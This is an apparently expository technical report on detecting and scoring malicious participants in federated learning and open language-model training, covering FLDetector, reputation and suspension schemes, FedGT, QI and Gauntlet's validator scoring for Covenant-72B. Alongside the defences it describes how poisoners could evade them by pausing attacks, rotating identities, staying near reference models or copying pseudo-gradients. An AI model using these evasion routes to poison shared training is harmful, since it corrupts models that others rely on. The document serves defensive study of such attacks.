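*FLDetector* (2022) doesn't compare participants' updates directly with each other. The server predicts each participant's next update from its previous one:

predicted update = previous update + H × (change in the shared model)

H is an estimate of how updates change as the model moves. Suppose a participant last sent 2.0, the parameter has moved by −0.5 and H is 0.8. The server then predicts an update of 2.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 1.6. An update of 1.5 differs from this by 0.1, and an update of −1.6 differs by 3.2. The server averages each participant's errors over ten rounds, removes participants whose average error is suspiciously large and restarts training.

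This could be fairer to hospital H than comparing it with the other hospitals, because H's updates are unusual but may still be consistent. However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports that FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious participants accurately, and attributes the weakness of such defences to non-IID data.

Intermittent attacks are a problem here too, because an attacker can pause until its bad rounds drop out of the ten-round window and its average error returns to the level of honest participants.

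### Down-weighting, suspension and removal

A low reputation can have several consequences, and a scheme needs stronger evidence for those that are harder to reverse.

Down-weighting requires the least evidence, because an honest participant who is down-weighted by mistake still contributes something. It suits participants that *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) calls unreliable. Some of their data is poor, which makes their updates look malicious, but they may also hold examples of classes that few others have.

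A lower weight doesn't stop an extreme update, however. Take the first example again, in which B sends −50 while A and C propose 1.0 and 1.5. If the server cuts B's weight to a fifth, B counts as 20 training examples instead of 100, and the merged update is

(100 × 1.0 + 20 × (−50) + 200 × 1.5) / 320 = −1.9

which still pushes the parameter in the wrong direction. FLARE therefore also shortens long updates to the median length, here 1.5. B's update becomes −1.5, and the merged update is +1.2.

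Suspension is appropriate after repeated bad verdicts from different reviewers, or after one clearly dangerous update. The scheme should keep testing a suspended participant's updates without merging them, because otherwise the participant cannot restore its reputation. RepuNet does this by rejecting only the current model and rating the neighbour again in the next round. Suspension also leaves time to find out whether the cause was an attack, a software fault or unusual data. For a participant like H, this requires finding a reviewer with suitable examples before extending the suspension.

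Permanent removal requires evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' own data, such as two contradictory signed statements. PoCQ, for example, permanently removes participants for proven contradictions but only suspends them for a poor record. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal of suspects "a decision of high risk". *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* reports that existing detection methods often misclassify honest participants, especially when attackers combine targeted and untargeted poisoning.

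Even rare mistakes add up when removal is permanent. Suppose a federation has 80 honest and 20 malicious participants and wrongly removes each honest participant with a probability of 0.1 per cent per round. After 1,000 rounds, it will have removed about 51 of the 80. If the malicious participants have avoided detection, their share will have risen from 20 to 40 per cent, close to the point at which medians and majority votes fail.

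### Newcomers and absences

A newcomer has no record, so the scheme needs a starting value. *Fast, Private, and Protected* starts everyone at its maximum of 1, and FLARE starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newcomers start at zero in the co-utility scheme of Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues.

A high starting value lets new participants contribute immediately, but it also rewards attackers for returning under a new name. An excluded participant in FLARE could regain substantial influence this way. With a low starting value, regaining influence takes time. In the running reputation above, a newcomer that starts at 0 needs seven good rounds to pass 0.5 with λ = 0.9, and 69 with λ = 0.99. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated two participants who changed their behaviour in round 100. The one who turned malicious lost reputation quickly, while the one who turned honest gained it slowly. The researchers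 argue that this slow gain discourages attackers from starting again under new names. However, a new hospital with valuable data also has little influence at first, and a patient attacker can still build up several identities at the same time.

A scheme can also record how certain each reputation is, so that a newcomer doesn't look the same as an established participant with mixed results. OpenSkill, a rating system for games that is also used in some open language-model training, does this.

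Absences cause a different problem. If a neighbour's model doesn't arrive, RepuNet halves its scores for changed parameters and punctuality. Suppose a neighbour has perfect scores and all four signals have equal weight. After three missed rounds in a row, its result for the current round is

(1 + 1 + 0.125 + 0.125) / 4 = 0.56

which is below the threshold of 0.6, although the neighbour has sent nothing harmful. FLARE also counts missed rounds and irregular response times against a participant. This makes sense if the aim is to keep training on schedule, but it penalises phones with poor connections. Keeping separate records for availability and for the quality of updates avoids the confusion. A good reputation can fade during a long absence, since someone may have taken over the device in the meantime. A bad one shouldn't, or attackers could clear their records by waiting.

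Methods that rely on a participant's own history are especially sensitive to gaps in it. FLDetector assumes that everyone takes part in every round. If a server picks each phone in only 1 per cent of rounds, a phone's previous update is typically about 100 rounds old, and collecting ten updates from it takes about 1,000 rounds. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) uses the shared model from the previous round as a reference when a participant's record is too old or the participant takes part only once. This lets the check continue, but a newcomer with unusual data then has to resemble the shared model instead of its own past.

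### Returning under a new name

Changing identity undermines FLDetector more than resetting a few points of reputation would. A new account has no previous update, so the server can't predict its update in the first round and needs ten more rounds to fill the window. An attacker who changed accounts every few rounds would never build a full record. If the server removed one of these accounts and restarted training, the attacker could register again and force another restart.

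Momentum also depends on participants staying honest or malicious from round to round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives an example with three participants, only one of whom is malicious at any time. When a participant becomes honest again, its running average still contains its earlier harmful updates, and with β = 0.99 their influence lasts for roughly 100 rounds. If the malicious role rotates among the three faster than that, all three running averages stay biased.

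Better records can't fully protect training if different participants can be malicious in each round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that, in this case, their proof of a lasting error applies to every method, including those that remember past rounds. They suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. FLARE assumes that participants can't forge identities, and RepuNet leaves Sybil identities out of scope.

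Registration is easy for forty hospitals that already have contracts with each other. In an open network, a deposit or a long trial period can make it harder to create new identities, although both also deter honest newcomers. Excluding an account achieves little when new accounts are free and the operator can't check who owns them, so FedReview evaluates each update without keeping a history.

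## What evaluation costs in computing, bandwidth and privacy

A scheme that keeps no history, like FedReview, has to test every update from scratch. For each test, a reviewer downloads an update and runs the updated model on its own examples. These downloads can use far more bandwidth than training, and reviewers could use them to learn about other participants' data.

### The cost of full review

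Suppose that ten participants train in a round and ten reviewers test all ten updates. ResNet-18, a common image model, has about 11.2 million parameters. At four bytes each, an update takes up about 45 MB, so the reviewers together download

10 updates × 10 reviewers × 45 MB = 4.5 GB

per round. Ordinary training traffic consists of ten downloads of the current model and ten uploads of updates:

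10 participants × 2 × 45 MB = 0.9 GB

Review therefore takes five times as much traffic as training. With R reviewers per update, the ratio of review traffic to training traffic is R/2 for any size of model. Three reviewers would bring it down to 1.5. If all 100 participants in a federation train and each reviews every update, as in FIDELIS, the ratio rises to 50 and review takes 450 GB per round.

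The size of the model determines whether reviewers can keep up. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, one reviewer needs 36 seconds to download ten updates of 45 MB each. For a language model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, downloading ten updates takes about three hours. Jin, Hu and colleagues, in *Lightweight Blockchain-empowered Secure and Efficient Federated Edge Learning*, name high communication overhead as an obstacle to real-world use even without such reviews.

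Computing is usually the smaller problem. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as testing on it, because training also has to calculate how to change each parameter. A participant that makes five passes over 500 examples does the equivalent of 7,500 tests. A reviewer that tests the current model and ten updates on 100 examples each does 1,100 tests, or about 15 per cent as much work.

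This changes if reviewers retrain what they receive, as VBFL's validators do. One training pass over 500 examples for each of ten updates takes as much computing as 15,000 tests, twice the work of a participant who trains. In the earlier timings, VBFL's validation took about twelve times as long as PoCQ's, and LBFL's about twice as long. Still, with 15 per cent of devices malicious, *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* reports 87 per cent accuracy for VBFL, 7.4 times the accuracy without its validation and stakes. But VBFL's validators could probably have made similar judgements without retraining.

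Blockchain-based schemes also need storage. *A Systematic Survey of Blockchained Federated Learning* (2021) points out that every participant may keep its own copy of the blockchain. If the chain stored ten updates of 45 MB per round, each copy would grow by 45 GB over 100 rounds. Storing only hashes of the updates avoids this growth.

### Checking only some of the updates

The simplest way to save is to review a random share of the updates. Let p be the probability that reviewers check a given update and d the probability that a check detects a harmful one. If an attacker sends a harmful update every time it takes part, the average wait for detection is

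1 / (p × d) rounds

For p = 0.2 and d = 0.8, this is 1/0.16 = 6.25 rounds. The reviewers catch the update in the last of these rounds, so on average 5.25 harmful updates get through first. The table applies the same calculation to the example with ten updates and ten reviewers.

| Share of updates checked | Review traffic per round | Average wait for detection | Harmful updates let through | Chance of surviving ten rounds |
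|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 GB | 1.25 rounds | 0.25 | Almost none |
| 50% | 2.25 GB | 2.5 rounds | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.9 GB | 6.25 rounds | 5.25 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.45 GB | 12.5 rounds | 11.5 | 43% |
| 5% | 0.23 GB | 25 rounds | 24 | 66% |

Checking a fifth of the updates (p = 0.2) reduces the computation for review to the same level as training, but it lets through about 20 times as many harmful updates as checking all of them. About one attacker in 20 survives 17 rounds at this rate, much longer than the average. These figures count only the rounds in which the attacker takes part, so if the server picks each participant for a tenth of the rounds, catching an attacker takes more than 60 rounds of training on average.

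The formula also assumes that every check is a new chance to detect the attacker. Suppose instead that reviewers always recognise 80 per cent of attackers and never recognise the rest, for example because nobody's data contains a backdoor's trigger. The average check still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a fifth of the attackers remain however many updates the reviewers check.

### Raising an alarm before checking individuals

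A scheme can also run a quick test on every update and a more demanding test on only a few, as Gauntlet does in open language-model training. This saves little if every update that passes the quick test still needs a full review. For example, if length and direction tests reject two of ten updates, review traffic falls only from 4.5 to 3.6 GB. The saving is much larger if most rounds need no individual reviews.

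*Kick Bad Guys Out!* assumes that attacks are rare, so a defence that discards updates in every round usually loses accuracy without any benefit. Its server first compares each participant's new model with the previous round's shared model and with the participant's own model from that round, if the server accepted it. The server merges all the models if every cosine similarity is at least 0.5, and otherwise examines each participant. In tests with four attackers among ten participants, this first check was right in at least 93 per cent of rounds.

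After an alarm, the server measures how far each model is from the previous shared model and removes those whose distance exceeds

mean distance + λ × standard deviation of the distances

The paper calls this the three-sigma rule, after a common test for outliers that uses λ = 3. But with many attackers, λ has to be much smaller. Suppose six honest models are at a distance of 1 and four malicious ones at a distance of 10. The mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 4.65. With λ = 3, the cut-off is 18.5, and all four attackers pass. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the experiments, the cut-off falls to 6.9, and the server removes all four.

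Such a low cut-off removes many honest participants. If everyone is honest and the distances follow a normal distribution, λ = 0.5 removes about 31 per cent of them. The method also assumes that at least half the participants are honest and that attackers don't adapt to the test. An attacker that adapts by staying close to both references is never flagged.

Peer reviewers could provide an alarm too, by testing only the merged model and examining individual updates if it looks worse than before. Ten reviewers would download 0.45 GB per round for this. If one round in 20 led to a full review, the average would be

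0.45 + 4.5 / 20 = 0.68 GB

or 15 per cent of the cost of reviewing everything. The drawback is lower sensitivity, because in an equally weighted merge of ten updates, a harmful one has only a tenth of its original strength.

### Scoring reshuffled groups

Testing several updates together also saves work, as in the clustering version of FLShield. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts participants into new groups of three every round. The server measures how each group's combined update changes the shared model's performance and gives all three members the same score: −1 for a clear decline, 0 for little change and +1 for a clear improvement. (The paper's printed rule also gives −1 for an improvement, but its explanation makes sense only with +1.) A participant whose total falls too low has to leave. With 150 participants, the server tests 50 combined updates instead of 150 individual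 ones.

The reshuffling separates attackers from honest participants who happened to share a group with one. Suppose that a quarter of participants are malicious and that one attacker is enough to spoil a group. An attacker then gets −1 in every round. An honest participant gets −1 only if at least one of its two partners is malicious, which has a probability of

1 − 0.75² = 44%

After six rounds, every attacker has six bad scores, whereas an honest participant has only a 0.7 per cent chance of six in a row. If the limit is four bad scores, an honest participant has a 3.7 per cent chance of reaching it in four rounds. In experiments on four image datasets, SMTFL with a limit of six found all the attackers and wrongly removed between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest participants. With a limit of four, it wrongly removed up to 10.6 per cent.

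Honest participants need good scores to offset the bad ones, but late in training, when even good groups bring little improvement, they mostly get 0 instead of +1. If the attackers were still present, an honest participant's total would fall by 0.44 per round on average and reach −6 after about 14 rounds. Hospital H is the only one that treats a rare disease. If the server's test data has no examples of that disease, H's update may lower the score of every group H joins, and H's record will resemble an attacker's. SMTFL did remove more honest participants when data was strongly non-IID.

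SMTFL also keeps encrypted copies of past updates so that the server can subtract an attacker's contributions after removing the attacker. For the CIFAR-10 model, these copies took up 256 MB per participant, or 38 GB for all 150. Encryption and decryption each took about 0.8 seconds.

### Probing neighbours before downloading a model

In a network without a server, a participant can test a neighbour's model without downloading it. It sends the neighbour some test inputs, receives the model's predictions and compares them with its private labels. Sending 128 small colour images of 3 KB each to six neighbours takes 2.4 MB, while downloading their six 45 MB models would take 270 MB.

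Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *SAGE*, study how many such probes are worthwhile when a participant can download only one model per round. Their method starts with 16 examples and may continue to 32, 64 and 128. It chooses the best neighbour only if that neighbour's error rate is below the average of all neighbours by more than

2 × √( ln(2 × neighbours × stages / δ) / (2 × examples) )

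where δ is the accepted probability of a mistake. With six neighbours, four stages and δ = 0.1, the required margin is 88 percentage points after 16 examples and still 31 points after 128. Few neighbours are that much better than the average. When more examples seem unlikely to repay their cost, the participant stops and picks a neighbour at random.

Over 12 non-IID settings, the method used 24.5 per cent of the maximum number of probes and reached an average accuracy of 37.5 per cent. Always choosing the neighbour that looked best gave 35.1 per cent. Choosing at random without any probes gave 37.8 per cent, so probing didn't improve average accuracy in these tests. Each figure comes from a single run per setting.

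The experiments were about finding compatible neighbours rather than detecting attackers, and a defence would need a fallback other than random choice. If a fifth of the neighbours are malicious, a random choice picks an attacker one time in five. A participant without convincing evidence should keep its own model for that round. If it does download a neighbour's model, it should test that model again, because the neighbour could answer the probes with a good model and then send a harmful one.

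### What an update reveals about the data

An update can reveal the data used to compute it. If a model only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, one training step on a single example changes the weights by a multiple of that example, so anyone who sees the update can work out the example up to a scale factor. Larger models and many training examples make reconstruction harder, but it can still succeed. Zhao, Dong and colleagues reconstructed training images from individual participants' updates on all four of their datasets, within the first ten rounds of training.

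Peer evaluation shows each update to other participants, whereas without it only the server would see the update. In FedReview's standard experiment, ten of 100 participants train in each round and ten others review their updates. In any given round, the chance that one participant reviews a particular other participant's update is about 1 per cent. After 100 rounds, about 64 per cent of the other participants will have seen at least one update from a given participating hospital.

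Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates even from the server. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take the first example again, in which A, B and C send 1.0, −50 and 1.5. Suppose that A and B agree on 30, A and C on 12, and B and C on −5. They send

A: 1.0 + 30 + 12 = 43

B: −50 − 30 − 5 = −85

C: 1.5 − 12 + 5 = −5.5

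The random numbers cancel out in the sum, which is −47.5 with or without them. Real systems draw these numbers from such a large range that a masked update reveals nothing by itself. The server can detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify who caused it. Reviewers can't either, because they would need the individual updates to run a loss test.

A compromise is to reveal the sum of each small group's updates. In SMTFL, the three members of a group mask and combine their updates before sending them to the server. Zhao, Dong and colleagues could not reconstruct any images from the messages the members exchanged or from the sum. Two members who worked with the server could still expose the third member's update.

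### FedGT: finding attackers from overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses group testing, which laboratories also use to find a few infected people by testing mixed samples. Suppose one group contains participants 1, 2 and 4, and another contains 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group's sum fails the test, participants 2, 3 and 5 are probably honest, and suspicion falls on 1 and 4. If both sums fail, participant 2 could be responsible for both, or each group could have its own attacker. Testing more groups helps distinguish these cases.

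The experiments put 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each group uses secure aggregation, so the server receives eight sums.
2. The server tests each sum on 100 examples of its own and compares the final layers of the resulting models. It then clusters the groups by these two results.
3. The cluster with the best performance passes, and all other groups fail.
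4. From the pattern of passes and failures, the server calculates how likely each participant is to be malicious. It assumes that 5 per cent of the test results are wrong.
5. It removes the suspects and continues training with the others, again under secure aggregation.

The last step has two versions: a cautious one that removes only as many participants as the estimated number of attackers, and a strict one that removes everyone whose likelihood of being malicious exceeds a cut-off. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attackers labelled horses as deer, and the table shows the share of horses that the final model classified as deer. RFA is a robust aggregation rule that also works with secure aggregation.

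| Attackers, out of 15 | No defence | RFA | FedGT, cautious | FedGT, strict | Attackers known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 17.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 25.2% | 18.6% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

With five attackers, the strict version almost eliminated the attack, but it also removed honest participants. Overall accuracy was 76.5 per cent, compared with 80.5 per cent if the server had known who the attackers were. The loss was larger on non-IID images of skin lesions, where the average accuracy per class was 54.9 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent without any defence. In these tests, FedGT sometimes flagged honest participants with unusual data. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues argue that removing these participants can improve the model, but the same argument would also justify excluding hospital H.

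FedGT adds little traffic because it tests only once, in the first or fifth round. In that round, participants send 8 × 4 = 32 models for the test on top of the usual 15. Ordinary training over 30 rounds takes 30 × 15 = 450 models, so the test adds 7 per cent. RFA needs three times the usual traffic in every round. Peer reviewers could run FedGT's tests instead of the server, and would see only group sums.

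Overlapping groups can leak individual updates if the designer chooses them badly. Suppose that A, B and C hold 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, and the server sees the sums of all three pairs: 3.0 for A and B, 2.5 for A and C, and 3.5 for B and C. It can then calculate

(3.0 + 2.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 1.0

which is A's update. FedGT's eight groups rule this out, since no combination of their sums isolates fewer than four participants. The protection is therefore equal to secure aggregation among four participants, much weaker than among all 15.

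The method also fails if every group contains an attacker, because then every contributor looks malicious. In this design, the chance of this is at most 20 per cent with five attackers placed at random, but exceeds 20 per cent with more than five.

### QI: scoring participants by the rounds they took part in

Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, get information from ordinary rounds, without extra groups. Their method, QI, needs only the list of participants in each round and the change in the merged model's accuracy. Improvements normally shrink as training goes on, so QI looks for exceptions:

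- If a round improves the model more than the previous round did, its participants get +1 and those of the previous round get −1.
- If a round makes the model worse, its participants get −1.

Suppose that two participants train in each round:

| Round | Participants | Change in accuracy | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | +4 points | None |
| 2 | A and C | +1 point | None |
| 3 | B and D | +3 points | B and D +1, A and C −1 |
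| 4 | C and D | −1 point | C and D −1 |

C ends with −2, A with −1, D with 0 and B with +1. A lost a point only because it trained with C, and further rounds with other partners would help correct A's score.

Pejó and colleagues gave participants data with different shares of random labels and trained for 100 rounds. In all 12 setups, which had 5 to 100 participants, QI ranked participants by data quality better than chance, but it was less accurate with more participants. Apart from the random labels, all the data was IID.

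A curious server can infer anything that a defender can infer this way. Pejó and colleagues themselves call the leak "a bug, rather than a feature" and suggest preventing it by having everyone train in every round, hiding who took part or adding noise to the merged result. Each of these measures would also make QI less useful as a defence.

### Combining the two methods

QI needs a changing set of participants, but in a small federation of hospitals everyone usually trains in every round. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) solves this by applying QI's rules to FedGT's groups. It compares each group with the others in the same round and with those in neighbouring rounds, and adds up the scores over 20 rounds.

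The table shows results for 15 participants, five of them attackers who shifted all their labels by one class. The F1 score combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Skin images, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGT, best single round | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| FedGT, all rounds | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
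| QI's rules with FedGT's groups, all rounds | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Cosine similarity, with individual updates visible | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the combined method did much better than cosine similarity, although it used only group sums. This suggests that testing the performance of summed updates can be more informative than comparing the directions of all the individual updates. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the score of 0.84. The method also needs test data that resembles the participants' data.

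Testing in every round repeats the extra traffic that FedGT adds only once, and it may also weaken privacy. Late in training, a participant sends almost the same model in consecutive rounds, so the server could combine sums from different groupings, much as in the example with three pairs. FedGT's guarantee covers only a single round, and *Detect & Score* leaves designing safe groupings over many rounds to future work.

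### What zero-knowledge proofs certify

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The proof covers only the calculation it was made for, so it may not fully resolve the conflict between privacy and evaluation.

In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, the server proves it ran both stages of its check correctly. The proof prevents the server from excluding a rival hospital on a pretext, but it doesn't establish that the excluded participants were malicious. On a 16-core machine, creating the proof took 33 seconds for a small image model and 100 seconds for a larger one, even though it covered only one layer of each. At 100 seconds per round, 100 rounds would add almost three hours. Participants can verify a proof in three milliseconds.

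In *Security and Verifiability in Federated Learning*, Ghanta, Pradhan and colleagues have participants prove that they did their local training correctly. This could expose free riders who invent their updates. Like remote attestation, it doesn't stop an attacker who trains correctly on wrong labels.

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, use proofs to avoid relying on a trusted server. They warn that a malicious server can choose model parameters that expose participants' data even in aggregated updates. In their protocol, a randomly chosen committee aggregates the updates instead. Each participant splits its update into shares that reveal nothing on their own and sends one to each committee member. As long as most members are honest, the committee can calculate the merged result without seeing any individual update.

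Participants also have to prove that their updates have the permitted form. In the fastest version, an update contains only a 1 or a 0 for each parameter, meaning up or down. The committee checks that

x × (1 − x) = 0

which is true only for 0 and 1. B could therefore not send −50, which gives −2,550. It could still send 0 for every parameter that should go up. The proof limits B to one vote per parameter, and the scheme relies on honest participants to outvote it.

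With 1,000 participants and a model of 100,000 parameters, aggregation took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. A version of FLTrust took about six times as long and centred clipping about 30 times as long, though both needed far fewer rounds. Processor time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the fastest version would need roughly 86 minutes per round for a model the size of ResNet-18, also with 1,000 participants.

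## How open language-model training scores its contributors

Proofs of this kind would be far too slow for language models with billions of parameters. Gauntlet, a scheme for training such models over the internet, instead measures the loss of a few updates per round and pays participants according to the results. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scheme on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work. Anyone could join the training without approval. Gauntlet ran on Bittensor until its developers left in April 2026.

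Gauntlet is only partly peer evaluation. Validators with money at stake judge the participants, who never judge each other. But each participant merges the updates itself, on its own copy of the model.

The training text is public, which removes two of the problems that hospitals face. Validators can test updates on random samples of the shared text, and updates reveal no private data. But anyone can register under several names, and participants can see each other's updates.

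A round works as follows:

1. Each participant trains on text that the scheme assigns to it, and may use more.
2. It uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient to its own cloud storage within a short time window.
3. A validator runs quick checks on many participants and a loss test on a few.
4. The validator updates everyone's score and publishes the payments and the list of top participants.
5. All participants download the pseudo-gradients of the top group and merge them into their models.

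### The loss test and the ratings

The loss test is a version of the change-in-loss score:

LossScore = L(θ) − L(θ − β × Δ)

Here Δ is the pseudo-gradient, which points in the direction of rising loss, so the model moves against it. The validator measures both losses on the same random text. It sets β below the learning rate used in training, because a single pseudo-gradient is noisier than a merged one. Lidin and colleagues got more negative scores and less consistent rankings with larger steps.

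Even so, the same participant can get very different scores in consecutive rounds, so the validator uses only the order of the scores. In each round it ranks a random group of participants and enters the ranking into OpenSkill, which treats it like the result of a multiplayer game. Beating others raises a participant's rating, and beating highly rated ones raises it more. These ratings allow comparisons between two participants even if no validator has tested them in the same round.

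This matters because the tests are sparse. A validator that tests five of 25 participants each round will, on average, test each participant once every five rounds and any given pair in the same round only once every 30 rounds.

Lidin and colleagues simulated three participants, none of them malicious. One was normal, one trained on twice as much text, and one had fallen three rounds behind. The individual scores fluctuated widely, but the ratings soon separated the three.

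### Checking that participants did their own training

A copied pseudo-gradient gets as good a LossScore as the original. To detect copying, Gauntlet assigns different text to each participant in each round. The validator measures the LossScore on the participant's assigned text as well as on random text, and updates a running score μ in the same way as the running reputation described earlier:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × s

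The value of s is +1 if the pseudo-gradient helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. If an honest participant gets +1 in 80 per cent of its tests, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier has trained on someone else's text, so it gets +1 about half the time and its μ stays near zero.

The result is noisy for a single participant. With γ = 0.9, a copier's μ is typically about 0.23 above or below zero, so the copier will sometimes look mildly honest. Newcomers start at zero, and if a validator tests them only every five rounds, they take about 35 rounds to get halfway to their long-run score.

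The same test works against someone who submits the same pseudo-gradient from several accounts, because each account is assigned different text. It would be less effective if that person trained the pseudo-gradient on all the accounts' text. The pseudo-gradient might then help slightly more on each assigned text than on random text, and s depends only on which improvement is larger, not on the size of the difference.

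### Quick checks and the 0.75 penalty

The quick checks require no loss test. A participant fails if it sends nothing, misses the time window, uses the wrong format or has a model that differs too much from the validator's. For the last check, it sends two parameter values from each of the model's tensors (blocks of parameters), and the validator calculates

SyncScore = average difference between the participant's and the validator's values / α

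where α is the learning rate. In the first version of Gauntlet, merging keeps only the sign of each parameter's change, so each parameter moves up or down by exactly α per round. Dividing by α turns the difference into a rough number of missed rounds, and the limit is 3.

The estimate can be too low because parameter movements in opposite directions cancel out. If a participant misses four rounds in which every parameter moves the same way each round, its SyncScore is 4. If the directions are random, the score averages only 1.5, and the participant can fall about 15 rounds behind before its score exceeds the limit.

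Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75. After five failures, what remains is

0.75^5 = 0.24

or 24 per cent of the original value. The validator checks the top group in every round, so a participant that stops working properly soon loses its place. The rule has an odd side effect, however. If μ is already negative, multiplying it by 0.75 brings it closer to zero, so failing a check slightly improves the score.

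### From scores to payments

The validator multiplies the two results:

score = μ × OpenSkill rating

A participant with a rating of 30 and a μ of 0.6 scores 18. A copier with the same rating and a μ of 0.05 scores only 1.5. Each participant's share of the payment is then

share = (own score − lowest score)² / (sum of the same squares for all participants)

If two participants score 10 and 5 points above the lowest score, the squares of those margins are 100 and 25, so the first earns four times as much as the second. Squaring gives people a reason to concentrate their computers on one strong entry. Suppose the other participants' squares add up to 300. An owner with one entry 10 points above the lowest score gets 100/400, or 25 per cent of the payment. If the owner splits the computers between two entries that each score 5 points above the lowest, the entries together get 50/350, or 14 per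 cent.

This assumes that half the computers bring half the points. If both smaller entries were 8 points above the lowest score, their squares would add up to 128 and splitting would earn more than a single entry. The break-even point is 7.1 points each. Squaring also doesn't deter duplicates, since a second account with an equally good score earns as much as the first. Gauntlet relies on the assigned-text test to deter them.

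The payments also depend on the worst participant's score. If a new participant scores 5 points below the previous minimum, the two participants above lead the minimum by 15 and 10 points instead of 10 and 5, and the ratio between their payments falls from 4 to 2.25.

Everyone above the lowest score is paid, but only the top participants, 15 in the first run, contribute to the model, all with equal weight. Before averaging, participants rescale the selected pseudo-gradients to equal length so that one very long pseudo-gradient can't decide the sign of every change. With a single parameter, for example, fourteen values of +1 and one of −50 add up to −36, but after rescaling the sum is +13. Lidin and colleagues report that rescaling greatly reduced the influence of faulty and malicious participants, but they give no figures.

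### The first run: 1.2 billion parameters

The first public run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. In each round, validators tested five participants, and the top 15 contributed to the model. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained the same kind of model under central control with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, and 15 machines that each processed 400,000 tokens per round. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

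The two models performed almost equally. Both scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the openly trained model scored 71.4 per cent and the centrally trained model 71.9 per cent. On easy science questions, they scored 59.2 and 58.9 per cent respectively.

The open run also learned faster during its first half. Lidin and colleagues infer that the payments led participants to process more text or tune their training. They could only estimate that the open run processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the central run. The open run may therefore have needed more text to reach the same result.

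### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes Gauntlet's largest run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 different participants contributed. On average, 24.4 were active in a round, and 16.9 of the 20 allowed per round had their pseudo-gradients merged.

Each participant trained for 20 minutes, taking 30 local steps, and then sent a pseudo-gradient compressed more than 146-fold. Exchanging and merging the pseudo-gradients took another 70 seconds, so the machines spent about 94.5 per cent of the time training. This version scaled the pseudo-gradients relative to their median length instead of giving them all the same length.

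The table compares the model with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that approved participants trained over the internet, and with two models trained in data centres. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-Challenge contains difficult school science questions.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
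| Training tokens | 1.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Open to anyone | No | Yes | No | No |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8% | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag | 70.3% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| MMLU | 32.7% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B roughly matched the two data-centre models, although one of them, LLaMA-2, dates from 2023. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

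Participants in the "open to anyone" training needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which few people own. According to Learn Bittensor, participants who ran only the standard software on Templar, the developers' training platform, lost their registration because they couldn't compete. These requirements may also have made Sybil identities expensive, so the results may not apply to a scheme that people can join with ordinary computers.

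The competition made the training harder to measure. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, explains that the developers saw only pseudo-gradients and had to estimate how much text each participant had processed. When participants found faster ways to train, the developers shortened the time window. They later built a reinforcement-learning scheme that pays participants for generating model outputs. Templar Research's *grail-v0* reports that one processor running the standard software produced about 128 outputs per time window, while the top participant produced more than 7,000.

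### Why the runs don't measure protection against attackers

Both runs show that this kind of scoring can support the training of a useful model in an open network. They don't show how well it detects malicious participants, because nobody controlled or counted the attacks, or did a matching run with the validators switched off. Gauntlet may have removed many harmful updates, or few people may have sent any.

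Covenant-72B's participation figures don't settle the question either, because they count late uploads and deliberate attacks together. The merge left out an average of 7.5 active participants per round. Some were surplus, since the developers kept more participants active than they needed. But about three of the 20 places in the merge stayed empty on average, so the validator probably rejected some submissions for failing the checks. Lidin and colleagues mention low quality and suspected copying as reasons but don't say how common each was.

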